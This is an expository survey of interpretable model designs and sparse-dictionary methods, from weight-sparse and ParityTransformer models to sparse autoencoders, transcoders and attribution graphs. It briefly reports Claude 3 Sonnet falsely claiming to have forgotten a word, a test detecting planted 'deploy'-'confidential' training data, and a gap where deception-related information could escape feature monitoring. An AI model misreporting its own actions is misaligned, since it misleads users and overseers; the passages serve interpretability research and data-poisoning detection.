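Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of equal ability, both in training and in use. Graphics processors do most of their arithmetic in units that multiply large solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't fit into such blocks. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second in these units and about 60 trillion elsewhere. These figures alone suggest that skipping the zeros should be faster once fewer than 6% of the weights are nonzero. In practice, the researchers found it faster only below 1%, because fetching scattered numbers from memory is slow.

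Computing how each weight should change requires multiplying two dense matrices even when nearly all the weights are zero, and the optimizer stores running averages for every weight. Unless someone finds a way around this, a model that keeps 1 weight in 1,000 takes roughly as much compute to train as a dense model with 1,000 times as many nonzero weights. The researchers tried some shortcuts but mostly set them aside to run experiments faster.

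Adler and Shavit's results suggested that a network without superposition would lose little of its efficiency on hardware that skips zeros. Gao and colleagues doubt that such hardware can ever match dense hardware, because a chip needs extra space for the wiring that sends each weight to the right place. They expect that weight-sparse models will never be as capable as the most advanced models.

Gao and colleagues propose building a series of interpretable models up to about the level of GPT-3, hoping that the circuits they find also occur in larger dense models. They have also started training sparse models alongside dense ones, with maps between the two, to help interpret the dense models. In its post on the kinds of sparsity, the team accepts the drawback of training a new model from scratch because doing so makes the circuits so clean. Gao and colleagues are interested in combining sparse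 weights with a mixture of experts, which would leave most of the weights unused on any given token. They expect this to reduce the computation needed and to let a model have more nonzero weights before it starts computing in superposition.

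## Sparse bottlenecks and expert layers inside the model

A sparse bottleneck limits what can pass between parts of a network, whereas weight sparsity limits which parts are connected. At chosen points, the bottleneck replaces the activations with a sum of a few directions, or features, from a long list and discards the rest. A sparse autoencoder uses a similar list only to describe a finished model, which still computes with its original activations. Because a bottleneck is part of the model, the layer that reads from it can use only the listed features.

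### Codebook features

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, built such bottlenecks into small transformers. Each bottleneck has a codebook, a list of learned vectors called codes, usually 10,000 of them. The network compares an activation vector with every code by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. It then replaces the activation vector with the sum of the k most similar codes.

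A code is either in the sum or not, so small activations can't carry a hidden feature the way they might in a SoLU model. Codes also have no adjustable strength, so one code can't represent different features at different strengths, the way a neuron can. The bottleneck passes very little information. Choosing 8 codes out of 10,000 conveys at most 91 bits, and choosing 100 conveys at most 804, while 1,024 activations stored at 4 bits each hold 4,096.

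The researchers put codebooks on the outputs of attention heads or MLP layers, just before they reach the residual stream. They started from pretrained models and trained them further on the usual prediction loss, plus a term that keeps the chosen codes close to the activations they replace. In a 24-layer model with codebooks on the attention heads, next-token accuracy was about 46% after this further training, 31% when they froze the model and trained only the codes, and 28% when they trained the codes only to rebuild the frozen model's activations, as a post-hoc method would. They didn't tune these comparisons thoroughly, but the gap is large. The model has to adapt to its codebooks, so the codes describe the adapted model rather than the pretrained one.

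To test whether codes separate overlapping features, Tamkin and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states, each of which can move to ten others. The model reads each state as two digits. Its MLP layers have only 128 neurons, but it has to recognize the 100 states and 686 combinations of a state with the digit that follows. Codes identified the states with 97% precision, compared with 70% for the best neuron at the same detection rate. Swapping the active codes in the MLP layers for those of another state made the model predict almost as if it were in that state.

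The model in these tests used one code at a time, and only 64% of the transitions it generated were valid, compared with 97% for the original. A model with 128 active codes reached 96%, but the researchers did not analyze it. Some codes stood for several states, especially in later layers, and states that shared a code tended to have similar next tokens. This fits the argument about one-hot activations, because confusing two states does little harm if they lead to the same predictions. Each MLP codebook used at most 1,027 of its 10,000 codes, so a shortage of codes doesn't explain the sharing.

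Their largest language model had 410 million parameters and a loss of 2.41 on Wikipedia text without codebooks. With codebooks on the attention heads, the loss was 2.55 with 64 active codes and 2.74 with eight. The eight-code model, which they went on to interpret, was about as good as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters, which had a loss of 2.72. A single codebook per MLP layer gave a loss of 3.03 even with 100 active codes, but splitting each layer's output into 16 chunks with separate codebooks reduced it to 2.57.

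Many codes in the language models had a recognizable meaning, such as months or names starting with B. Activating the codes for football raised the share of generated texts that mentioned football from 7.5% to 95%. Codes also matched simple text patterns with over 30% higher average precision than the best neurons. That comparison somewhat favors codes, because the researchers wrote the patterns to fit codes they already understood.

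Giving each of the 24 MLP layers a codebook of 10,000 codes, with 1,024 numbers per code, adds about 246 million parameters, 60% as many as the model's original 410 million. With a million codes per layer, a size that some sparse autoencoders exceed, the codebooks would have 60 times as many parameters as the model. Comparing each activation with every code also slows the model. It generated 14.8 tokens per second without codebooks, 4.6 with them, and 7.2 with them and a fast search algorithm.

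### Computing directions instead of storing them

In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) avoided most of the memory use by not storing the directions. They assumed that any large set of nearly perpendicular directions would produce interpretable features, because the rest of the network can learn to use it. This let them choose a set that is easy to compute. Their model, the ParityTransformer, has a bottleneck in front of every MLP layer.

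Each feature has an index, written in binary, and each coordinate of its direction depends on a fixed set of the index's digits. The coordinate is +1/√d if those digits include an even number of ones and −1/√d if they include an odd number, where d is the width of the residual stream. For example, feature 6 is 0110 in binary. A coordinate that depends on the two middle digits is positive because they include two ones, and a coordinate that depends on the last two digits is negative because they include only one.

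The dot product of two such directions is the share of coordinates where their signs agree minus the share where they disagree. It is zero if they agree on exactly half. With random rules, any two directions would agree on about half, because their indices differ in at least one digit and a random rule is as likely as not to pick up the difference. Mack and colleagues wanted a guarantee, so they took their rules from an error-correcting code, a set of bit strings designed to stay distinguishable after some bits are corrupted. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 suggested the construction to them. It provides up to d² directions, and the overlap between any two is at most

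2/√d + 1/d

This is about 0.06 for d = 1,024 and 0.04 for d = 2,048. Any set of 32,768 directions in 1,024 dimensions must include two that overlap by at least 0.031, by the formula in the discussion of scaling, so the bound of 0.06 is about twice that minimum.

For d = 2,048, the rules take up 2,048 × 22 bits, or less than 6 kilobytes, and fit in a graphics processor's fastest memory. A stored dictionary of 32,768 directions would take up 67 million numbers per layer. The smaller size matters most for rare features, because loading an expert's weights from main memory is worthwhile if many tokens in a batch use them, but a rare feature might be active on only one token.

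The ParityTransformer still packs more features into the stream than it has dimensions, but unlike in an ordinary model, researchers know the feature directions in advance. The features also still interfere with one another. If 48 features are active at equal strength and d is 2,048, typical overlaps of about 0.02 with random signs add up to an error of roughly 0.15 in the reading of each one.

### Finding the active features

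Scoring every feature on every token would still be slow, so the model searches from the top down. In the three-level version with d = 1,024, the top level consists of the residual stream's own 1,024 dimensions, whose scores need no calculation because each is a single coordinate. The model keeps the 16 strongest. Each has 256 children at the next level, so the model scores 4,096 candidates and keeps 32. Each of those has 256 children at the bottom level, so the model scores 8,192 and keeps 64. In total it computes about 12,300 scores for a dictionary of more than 130,000 features.

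Flipping a fixed set of digits in a parent's index gives the index of a child. The same flips change the signs of the same coordinates for every parent, so one small matrix can score every parent's children using dense multiplication, the operation GPUs do best. But Mack and colleagues fixed the hierarchy before training, and a feature can be active only if one of its parents is, so the model has to fit its concepts to an arbitrary structure.

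In early experiments, as many as 90% of the features stopped being selected during training. Mack and colleagues fixed this by standardizing the scores, subtracting each feature's running average and dividing by its usual spread. If one feature typically scores 5 ± 1 and another 0.5 ± 0.1, raw scores of 6 and 0.9 become 1 and 4, so the second feature now scores higher because it is unusually active. Standardizing still lets features differ greatly in how often they occur, whereas the usual remedy in mixture-of-experts models, pushing the router to use all experts equally, would work against rare features.

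Scores can be positive or negative, and the model selects features by absolute value. A feature's positive and negative scores usually had unrelated meanings, much like the opposite pairs in the 2022 toy models, so Mack and colleagues counted each sign as a separate feature in their tests.

### What the ParityTransformer costs

Mack and colleagues trained ParityTransformers on 20 billion tokens and compared them with dense models of the same size and nearly the same loss. A dense model with 1.3 billion parameters needed 3 billion tokens to reach that loss, and one with 205 million needed 2.13 billion. ParityTransformers also took longer to process each token, so their total training time relative to a dense model is the ratio of tokens multiplied by the ratio of time per token.

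| ParityTransformer | Parameters | Tokens, relative to dense | Time per token, relative to dense | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, two levels | 1.3 billion | 6.7 | 1.22 | about 8 |
| Small, two levels | 205 million | 9.4 | 1.47 | about 14 |
| Small, three levels | 205 million | 9.4 | 2.06 | about 19 |

The paper's main estimate is 8–14 times the compute of a dense model at the 1.3-billion-parameter scale. The large model's own figure is about 8, and the upper end matches the small two-level model. Multiplying the large model's 6.7 by the small three-level model's 2.06 also gives about 14, but that combines figures from two different models.

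The fall from 9.4 to 6.7 is weak evidence that the overhead shrinks with scale, because it compares only two sizes and the two dense baselines followed different schedules. The large one completed its planned training, including the final stretch in which the learning rate falls. The small one was still at its peak learning rate when the researchers stopped it, 2.13 billion tokens into a planned 10 billion. A model stopped like this usually has a higher loss than one that finishes a shorter schedule, and a large dense model that they stopped early needed 6.82 billion tokens instead of 3 billion. The small model's true ratio is therefore probably above 9.4.

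Most of this compute is used in training. A finished ParityTransformer has about as many parameters as the dense model it matches, so running it should take only about 1.2 to 2.1 times as much compute, if speed in use resembles speed in training. Gao and colleagues' estimate of 100 to 1,000 times for weight-sparse models covered both training and use. An ordinary stored dictionary of the same width made training 3 to 16 times slower per token. In the large model with three levels, it would have brought the total to 14.2 billion parameters, and it didn't fit in memory.

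### How interpretable its features are

The interpretability tests at the larger size used a variant trained with two extra loss terms. One encourages a feature's strength to vary when it is active, and the other keeps the bottleneck's output close to its input. This variant had a slightly higher loss (2.842 compared with 2.808) and did worse than the dense model on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, so it probably needs somewhat more than 8 times as much compute as a dense model of equal ability.

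Mack and colleagues compared the ParityTransformer with sparse autoencoders trained on the dense model. The ParityTransformer did better on feature absorption, a fault in which a specific feature fires in place of a more general one that should also be active, with a score of almost zero. It was also slightly better when probes had to detect known concepts from a few features, scoring 0.80 compared with 0.79 and 0.77 for two kinds of autoencoder. But its features were harder to describe, scoring 0.80 on automated scoring of feature descriptions compared with 0.86 and 0.89 for the autoencoders.

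Another test measured how precisely researchers can change the model's behavior, using three tasks with known circuits. In one, the model completes "The nurse said that" with a pronoun. The researchers took a second prompt that calls for a different answer, such as one about a doctor, and changed one, two or four features to bring the activations closer to those for the second prompt. They then checked whether the answer flipped. The ParityTransformer needed fewer edits than the autoencoders on all three tasks, though the gap was smaller on the task that relies mainly on attention.

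The comparison was uneven. One edit could replace an active feature with a different one in the ParityTransformer, but an autoencoder needed two edits because each changed the strength of only one feature. The choice of layer may also have hurt the autoencoders. For the pronoun task and one about ranges of years, the researchers edited layer 1 of the dense model, because changing that layer at every token had the largest effect. But the edits changed only the last token, and little information about the nurse may have reached that token by layer 1. They edited the ParityTransformer at layers 6 and 10. The year task also had only 17 to 23 usable pairs of prompts per run.

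In a steering test, the researchers pushed each model's text toward a chosen topic. On a scale from 0 to 2, the ParityTransformer reached a topic score of about 0.23 and the dense model about 0.18, and the ParityTransformer lost less fluency. The grading instructions described 0.5 as very subtle hints, so on average neither method had much effect. The researchers steered every layer of the ParityTransformer but only the middle layer of the dense model, since that worked best for each.

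The most practical result came from tracing behavior to training data. Mack and colleagues trained the small model further on text in which "deploy" was followed by "confidential" in 1,024 places. They then searched for 100 of the altered documents among 12,800 clean ones. ParityTransformer features found them about as well as autoencoder features did, although precision was low for both. The ParityTransformer's features come with the model, whereas the autoencoder method needed a separate autoencoder for each of the 12 layers.

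### Why attention has no bottleneck

Even autoencoders trained on random networks can score well on standard tests, so a good score doesn't prove that a model uses the features an autoencoder finds. Mack and colleagues argue that the bottleneck in a ParityTransformer settles this question, because an MLP layer receives only the listed features and can't use anything else.

This guarantee covers only what MLP layers read. Attention layers read the full residual stream, including everything the bottlenecks leave out, and can carry it from token to token. The final prediction also comes directly from the stream. A search for a feature related to deception could therefore cover every MLP input and still miss information that only attention uses. MLP layers also keep their ordinary dense neurons, which may be polysemantic, so identifying a layer's inputs doesn't explain how it computes its output.

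Mack and colleagues tried a bottleneck in front of attention. It reached a similar loss, but the features seemed harder to interpret. They think an MLP layer approximates a very wide network in which few neurons are active and few are connected, but they see no equally good account of how to break attention into parts. These were early experiments in which they judged the features by eye, so the results show that this bottleneck didn't suit attention but don't rule out others.

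### Experts as a wide, sparse layer

The top-down search is a kind of mixture-of-experts routing. Other researchers have used experts more directly, training many of them and hoping that each expert, or each neuron within it, will have one meaning. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to think this is possible, since a mixture with one expert per feature can reproduce any linear function of inputs built from a few nearly perpendicular features. In vision models, *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) found that experts specialized steadily more in single image classes as their number rose from 32 to 1,024.

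*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) treats the neurons inside the experts as the units of analysis. The mixture becomes a single very wide MLP layer, with most neurons at zero, if the neurons of all the experts are listed side by side and each is multiplied by the weight its expert received. For example, with 64 experts of 1,000 neurons each and two experts running, the layer has 64,000 neurons, of which at most 2,000 are active.

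They first tested whether width and sparsity help by training eight-layer transformers on records of chess games. Chess positions have properties that researchers can check, and these served as the known true features. Each model's score measured how well its best neuron for each property detected that property. A model with MLP layers 16 times as wide as the 512-dimensional residual stream scored 0.53. A model with layers four times as wide scored 0.45 with a sparse autoencoder, which brought its total parameter count to about the same. However, the search for the best unit had 8,192 candidates in the wide layer and only 4,096 in the autoencoder. Making the activations sparser usually helped, but the sparsest models weren't always the best.

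Their design, MoE-X, differs from an ordinary mixture of experts in two ways. The experts use ReLU, which sets many neurons to exactly zero, and the router chooses the experts with the fewest neurons estimated to fire. Running every expert to count them would defeat the purpose of routing, so the router estimates the number from each expert's weights. It treats the inputs to an expert's neurons as draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected share of active neurons is then Φ(μ/σ), the probability that a standard normal variable is below μ/σ. If this ratio is −1 for one expert and −2 for another, about 16% of the neurons should fire in the first and about 2% in the second, so the router would choose the second.

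Taken alone, this rule would favor an expert in which no neurons fire. The prediction loss has to counteract this, because such an expert contributes nothing. The router also doesn't directly measure whether an expert is relevant to the token, so training has to make experts with few active neurons useful.

Yang and colleagues, who developed MoE-X, report that in their own tests it performs about as well as dense models on chess and language, has better perplexity (a measure of prediction error) than GPT-2, and has neurons that are more interpretable than the units of sparse autoencoders. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so beating it doesn't show how much performance MoE-X loses compared with a dense model trained on the same data with the same compute.

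Park, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *Monet*, used whole experts as the units instead, with 262,144 in each layer. Storing that many experts separately would be impractical, so they factorized them, which makes the number of parameters grow only with the square root of the number of experts. For example, 512 first halves and 512 second halves can be paired in 512 × 512 = 262,144 ways. A layer built like this would store 1,024 halves, but each half would belong to 512 experts, so a researcher could switch off an expert but couldn't edit its weights without changing others.

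Park and colleagues trained Monet's experts as part of the language model from the start, because they consider the performance lost by inserting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction a serious drawback. They report that different experts hold different knowledge, and that they could remove knowledge of a subject, a language or toxic text without harming general performance. Because these edits were made to the finished model, they don't show how much ability Monet lost compared with an ordinary model trained with the same resources.

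It is still unclear whether such experts can match sparse autoencoders. *a research bet on sae like expert architectures*, an informal status report, describes an attempt to build layers of this kind from Monet and PEER, another design with a very large pool of experts. It presents failure as useful too, because a failed attempt would help explain why a sparse decomposition is harder to build into a model than to extract from one.

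### Bottlenecks made of named concepts

In all these designs, training determines what the features mean, and researchers have to work out the meanings afterwards. A concept bottleneck model instead starts from a list of named concepts. In the original version, people label the training data with concepts, the model learns to predict them, and a simple final layer makes its decision from those predictions alone. An image classifier might first estimate "red breast" and "short beak" and then choose a species. Newer versions reduce the labeling by having another model supply the concepts.

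Designers can also impose such a bottleneck without labels, but this doesn't guarantee one meaning per feature. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) studied an image classifier called QPM, whose final layer describes each class with at most five features, each either assigned or not. They argue that this structure rules out superposition in these features, yet the features were still polysemantic. On a mixture of bird and car photographs, individual features responded to both birds and cars.

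A classifier can still tell gulls from cars when one of its five features responds to both a gull's wing and a car's bumper, because the other four distinguish them. With 50 features there would be about 2.1 million possible sets of five, far more than the number of classes. Norrenbrock and colleagues split each feature after training by grouping images according to which neurons inside the network were active, which separated the bird and car meanings perfectly. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, splitting also shortened the list of candidate classes needed to include the right answer 88% of the time to 66% of its previous length. The mixed meanings had been raising the scores of wrong classes, so splitting them improved the classifier as well as the explanation.

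CB-LLM and Guide Labs' Steerling-8B apply concept bottlenecks to language models, where choosing the list of concepts is harder. A bird classifier needs perhaps a few hundred concepts, but predicting ordinary text depends on far more than anyone could name. If the bottleneck admits only named concepts, the model loses whatever the list omits. If the designers add an unlabeled channel to recover the omitted information, the model can use it to carry information that the named concepts don't describe, much as SoLU models may have done with small activations. A model could then have thousands of readable concepts but make most of its predictions without them. Removing the unlabeled channel and measuring the rise in loss would show how much the model depends on it.

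## Recovering features after training with sparse dictionaries

Training with weight sparsity, bottlenecks or expert layers produces a new model, which may work differently from the one people use. Post-hoc decomposition instead trains a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the existing model's activations from a dictionary of directions. Anthropic's interpretability team chose this method for its 2023 paper after one-hot activations failed to give each neuron a single meaning.

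### Rebuilding one activation from two directions

Researchers pick one place in a trained model, such as the output of an MLP layer, run a large amount of text through the model and record the activation vector x at each token. The autoencoder then processes x in two steps:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The first step, the encoder, computes a strength f_i for every feature. The second, the decoder, rebuilds the activation as x̂. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction, and the decoder adds up these directions, each multiplied by its strength, along with a constant b_d. Training adjusts both matrices and the biases to minimize

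‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty proportional to the total strength of the features, which keeps most of them at zero on any given token.

Suppose the activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0). With biases of zero, a suitable encoder has the rows (1, −0.75), (0, 1.25) and (−1, 0.75). For the activation (4.2, 1.6), the encoder computes 3, 2 and −3, and the ReLU sets the last to zero. The decoder then computes 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8), which equals the original activation, (4.2, 1.6).

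The encoder's rows differ from the decoder's directions because the first two directions overlap. If the encoder used the decoder's directions as its rows, it would compute 4.2 and 3.8 instead of 3 and 2.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate the strengths of features. If λ is 0.8, strengths of 3 and 2 give a penalty of 4. Strengths of 2.75 and 1.75 lower the penalty to 3.6 and add only 0.2 of squared error, so they reduce the total loss. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues believe that this shrinkage significantly harms autoencoders of any size (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024).

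A top-k rule avoids it. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI dropped the penalty, kept only the k largest readings on each token and set the rest to zero. With k = 2, the strengths in the example stay at 3 and 2. The rule also removes many of the weak activations that are hardest to interpret, but it makes every token use the same number of features, which the researchers think is probably not ideal. (Gao later led the work on weight-sparse transformers.)

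As with activation penalties in ordinary networks, rescaling can also lower this penalty without changing x̂, by making a feature weaker and its direction longer in proportion. Two fixes are to keep every direction at length 1 or to multiply each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction.

Other algorithms can find sparse decompositions, and some are more powerful than an autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic ones but chose the autoencoder, partly because it can handle billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model can't access. Finding the exact sparse solution is computationally very hard, and the model isn't solving that problem, whereas an autoencoder resembles one of the model's own MLP layers. An autoencoder is also a neural network and trains like one, which eased a worry from 2022 that dictionary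 learning would need engineering unlike anything AI laboratories already did.

### What the method gains and what it adds

The method doesn't change the model being studied, so researchers can apply it to one already in use, as Templeton and colleagues did with Claude 3 Sonnet.

Training one sparse dictionary yields features for many concepts, including ones that researchers wouldn't have known to look for. For example, when Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet to forget a word, which it cannot do, it claimed to have complied. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before that answer. When the researchers held this feature at twice its usual maximum, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget it.

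The tradeoff is that researchers must also train and check the dictionary. The original model never computes the features f and continues to use the activations x, including whatever the reconstruction x̂ leaves out. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the model uses the features.

### Dead features and the size of the dictionary

In large dictionaries, many features stop firing during training and then get no gradient that could revive them. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset such features to match activations that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly. Gao and colleagues initialized each encoder row parallel to its decoder direction. They also trained the dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones, which added about 10% to the computation. With neither measure, up to 90% of the features died in their tests.

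| Studied model | Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer (2023) | 4,096 | 4% | about 3,900 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | 1 million | 2% | about 1 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | 4 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | 34 million | 65% | about 12 million |
| GPT-4 (2024) | 16 million | 7% | about 15 million |

The GPT-4 dictionary therefore had more working features than the Sonnet dictionary twice its size. The 2024 papers counted a feature as dead if it didn't fire in 10 million tokens, and the 2023 paper used a threshold of 100 million. A feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would nearly always count as dead under either rule, even if it worked perfectly.

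No one knows how many features a dictionary should have, a problem Elhage and colleagues expected in 2022. Larger dictionaries tend to split features into narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64 text in a dictionary of 512, three in one of 4,096 and many more in one of 16,384. In Sonnet, one San Francisco feature split into two and then eleven as the dictionary grew. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that a small dictionary gives a coarse summary of the features that an unlimited one would contain, which would make the exact number less important.

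Small dictionaries can miss features that larger ones find. Near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the two larger Sonnet dictionaries had features for earthquakes, and the smallest had nothing similar. Reconstruction error can't determine the right dictionary size. As Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely wide dictionary could give every possible activation its own direction. It would reconstruct every activation with one active feature per token, without explaining any of them.

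### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One feature in the 4,096-feature dictionary responded to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. Arabic script accounted for 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired, and for 98% of those on which it fired strongly. No single neuron behaved similarly, and the closest match responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

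To find out whether such features were typical, a single author rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which was which. The examples came from the whole range of activation strengths, which corrected a weakness of the SoLU study. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, and anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable.

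Templeton and colleagues applied the method to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer has neurons, so training the dictionary takes less compute. It also collects the output of all earlier layers, which helps when one feature is spread over several layers. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

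Many of Sonnet's features were more abstract than those of the one-layer model. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to the bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Another feature responded to many kinds of programming error, including misspelled variables and division by zero, but not to a misspelling in English prose. Forcing this feature on made the model report an error in correct code.

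The largest Sonnet dictionary was still far from complete. Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. They think they were quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding every feature.

Gao and colleagues trained their largest autoencoder on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, taken five-sixths of the way through the network. They did not have enough compute to train it until it stopped improving. They also report that many randomly sampled activations of the GPT-4 features did not yet fit a single meaning well enough.

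A common measure of a sparse autoencoder's quality compares the model's loss when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activations to its loss when the activations are set to zero. By this measure, Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% of the MLP layer's contribution with 4,096 features and 94.5% with 131,072, and Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 autoencoder scored 98.2%. But setting a residual stream to zero damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues also found that an ordinary model would need only 10% of GPT-4's training compute to match the loss of GPT-4 with the autoencoder inserted.

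### What the dictionaries cost

Anthropic did not publish Sonnet's size, so outsiders can't work out how much compute its dictionaries took to train, but they can make rough estimates for the other two models. The largest dictionary for the one-layer model has 134 million weights. Training it on 8 billion examples, at the usual six operations per weight per example, takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or less than two hours on one Nvidia H100 running at full speed.

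OpenAI has not published the width of GPT-4's residual stream, but if it has 10,000 dimensions, an autoencoder with 16 million features has about 320 billion weights. Its encoder alone would need about 1.3 × 10²² operations to process 40 billion tokens, or five months on one H100. These figures exclude the computation needed to run GPT-4 and produce the activations. Gao and colleagues trained the autoencoder in 512 parts. They also wrote code that skips inactive features, which saves up to five-sixths of the computation and leaves most of the rest in the encoder.

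Rarer concepts require much larger dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary with n live features has about a 50% chance of containing a concept that occurs slightly less than once per n tokens. Capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would therefore take about a billion live features, 83 times as many as their largest dictionary had.

Training computation is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training tokens. If the number of features increases 83-fold and each feature needs a fixed number of examples, the tokens must also increase 83-fold, so computation increases about 7,000-fold. Gao and colleagues measured slower growth on GPT-4, where the tokens needed rose as the number of features to the power 0.65. At that rate, computation would increase about 1,500-fold, but they expect the trend to break down eventually because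 each feature would have ever fewer examples.

All of this is for one layer. Templeton and colleagues estimate that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model, which they call untenable. Both teams suggest building autoencoders as mixtures of experts, so that each token is compared with only part of the dictionary.

### Transcoders

An autoencoder identifies the features at one point in a model but doesn't show how the model computes later features from earlier ones. An MLP layer usually sits between two such points, and a feature may act through a very large number of its neurons. The feature's effect depends on which of those neurons are active, which depends on the rest of the input. A researcher might find that a feature for Polish surnames triggers a later feature in one sentence without learning whether it does so in others.

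Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced the MLP layer with a wider and sparser one, called a transcoder. It has the same form as an autoencoder, but its target is the layer's output instead of its own input:

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ z_i

Here TC(x) is the transcoder's output and z_i is the strength of its feature i. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream. The direct contribution of feature i in one layer to feature j in a later layer is

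z_i × (decoder vector of i · encoder vector of j)

If feature i has a strength z_i of 3 and the dot product is 0.5, it adds 1.5 to the reading of feature j. The dot product stays the same on every input, and only z_i changes. When an attention head carries the information from one token to another, the contribution is a similar product, multiplied by the share of attention that the head gives to the earlier token. Researchers can build up a circuit by starting from one feature, finding its largest contributors, and then finding the contributors to those.

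The fixed part is useful even without any example text. For one feature in GPT-2 Small, Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied its encoder vector by every token's embedding. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggested that the feature mainly detects Polish surnames. But a large dot product doesn't prove that a connection matters. Two features may never be active together, and their vectors may overlap only because the model has packed so many features into the same space. Templeton and colleagues worry that such interference will make circuits hard to understand.

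Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In a blind comparison on a 410-million-parameter model, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 autoencoder features, a difference too small to mean much. But 16 of the interpretable autoencoder features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with six of the transcoder features. The judges saw only the examples that activated each feature most strongly, so they could have judged a feature interpretable even if it had a second meaning at weaker activations.

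### Attribution graphs

Ordinary transcoders treat each layer separately, but a model may build up one feature over several layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In an 18-layer model such as the one they studied, this requires 18 + 17 + … + 1 = 171 sets of decoder vectors, compared with 18 for separate transcoders.

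Replacing every MLP layer with the transcoder gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers but computes with interpretable features instead of MLP neurons. Each layer's errors feed into the next, so the replacement model often disagrees with the original. With the largest cross-layer transcoder, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of prompts, according to a summary on Knowledge Atlas, a site of notes on research papers.

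To study a specific prompt, researchers therefore build a local replacement model. As Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains, this model adds the reconstruction error back at each layer to restore the original MLP outputs. If an MLP layer outputs (2.0, 1.0) and the transcoder predicts (1.7, 1.1), the correction is (0.3, −0.1). Researchers also freeze the attention patterns and the normalization layers' scaling at their values for that prompt. With these fixed, every direct effect of one feature on another is linear, so the contributions to a feature's reading add up.

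The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the possible next tokens and the error at each layer, and whose edges are the direct effects between them. An error node shows how strongly the unexplained part of a layer influenced later features, but not what that part represents. If most of the influence on an answer comes from error nodes, the graph explains little, even though the local replacement model reproduces the original's output exactly. The graph also can't explain why the attention heads attended to particular tokens, because their attention patterns are fixed in advance.

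In companion work on the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic researchers found that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and all the cases they describe in detail come from that quarter. Even a readable graph may show the wrong mechanism. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* finds that, in a toy model, these transcoders can represent a computation with several steps as a sum of single steps.

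The tools soon spread beyond Anthropic. The open-source Python package *circuit-tracer* computes attribution graphs for any model that has transcoders, and lets users test a graph's predictions by changing a feature's strength. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode published replications and extensions of the method on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features.

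By 2026, researchers were also using sparse autoencoders as routine tools in other work, such as the studies of expert routing and the ParityTransformer. But each dictionary describes one layer of one model, and a new model needs a new dictionary. The 34-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet and the 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4 describe models that Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced several times.

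## How faithful the recovered features are

A dictionary of features describes a model faithfully if the model computes with those features. Nobody can check this directly in a large model, because its true features are unknown. Mack and colleagues point out that researchers use the word "feature" for three things: a direction that an autoencoder returns, a component that the model's later computation depends on, and a property of the data, such as being a noun. An autoencoder's direction can track nouns very well even if nothing later in the model uses it.

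### What the reconstruction leaves out

Inserting an autoencoder into GPT-4 raised the model's loss, which showed that the dictionary doesn't capture all of the model's information. The loss alone doesn't show which information is missing.

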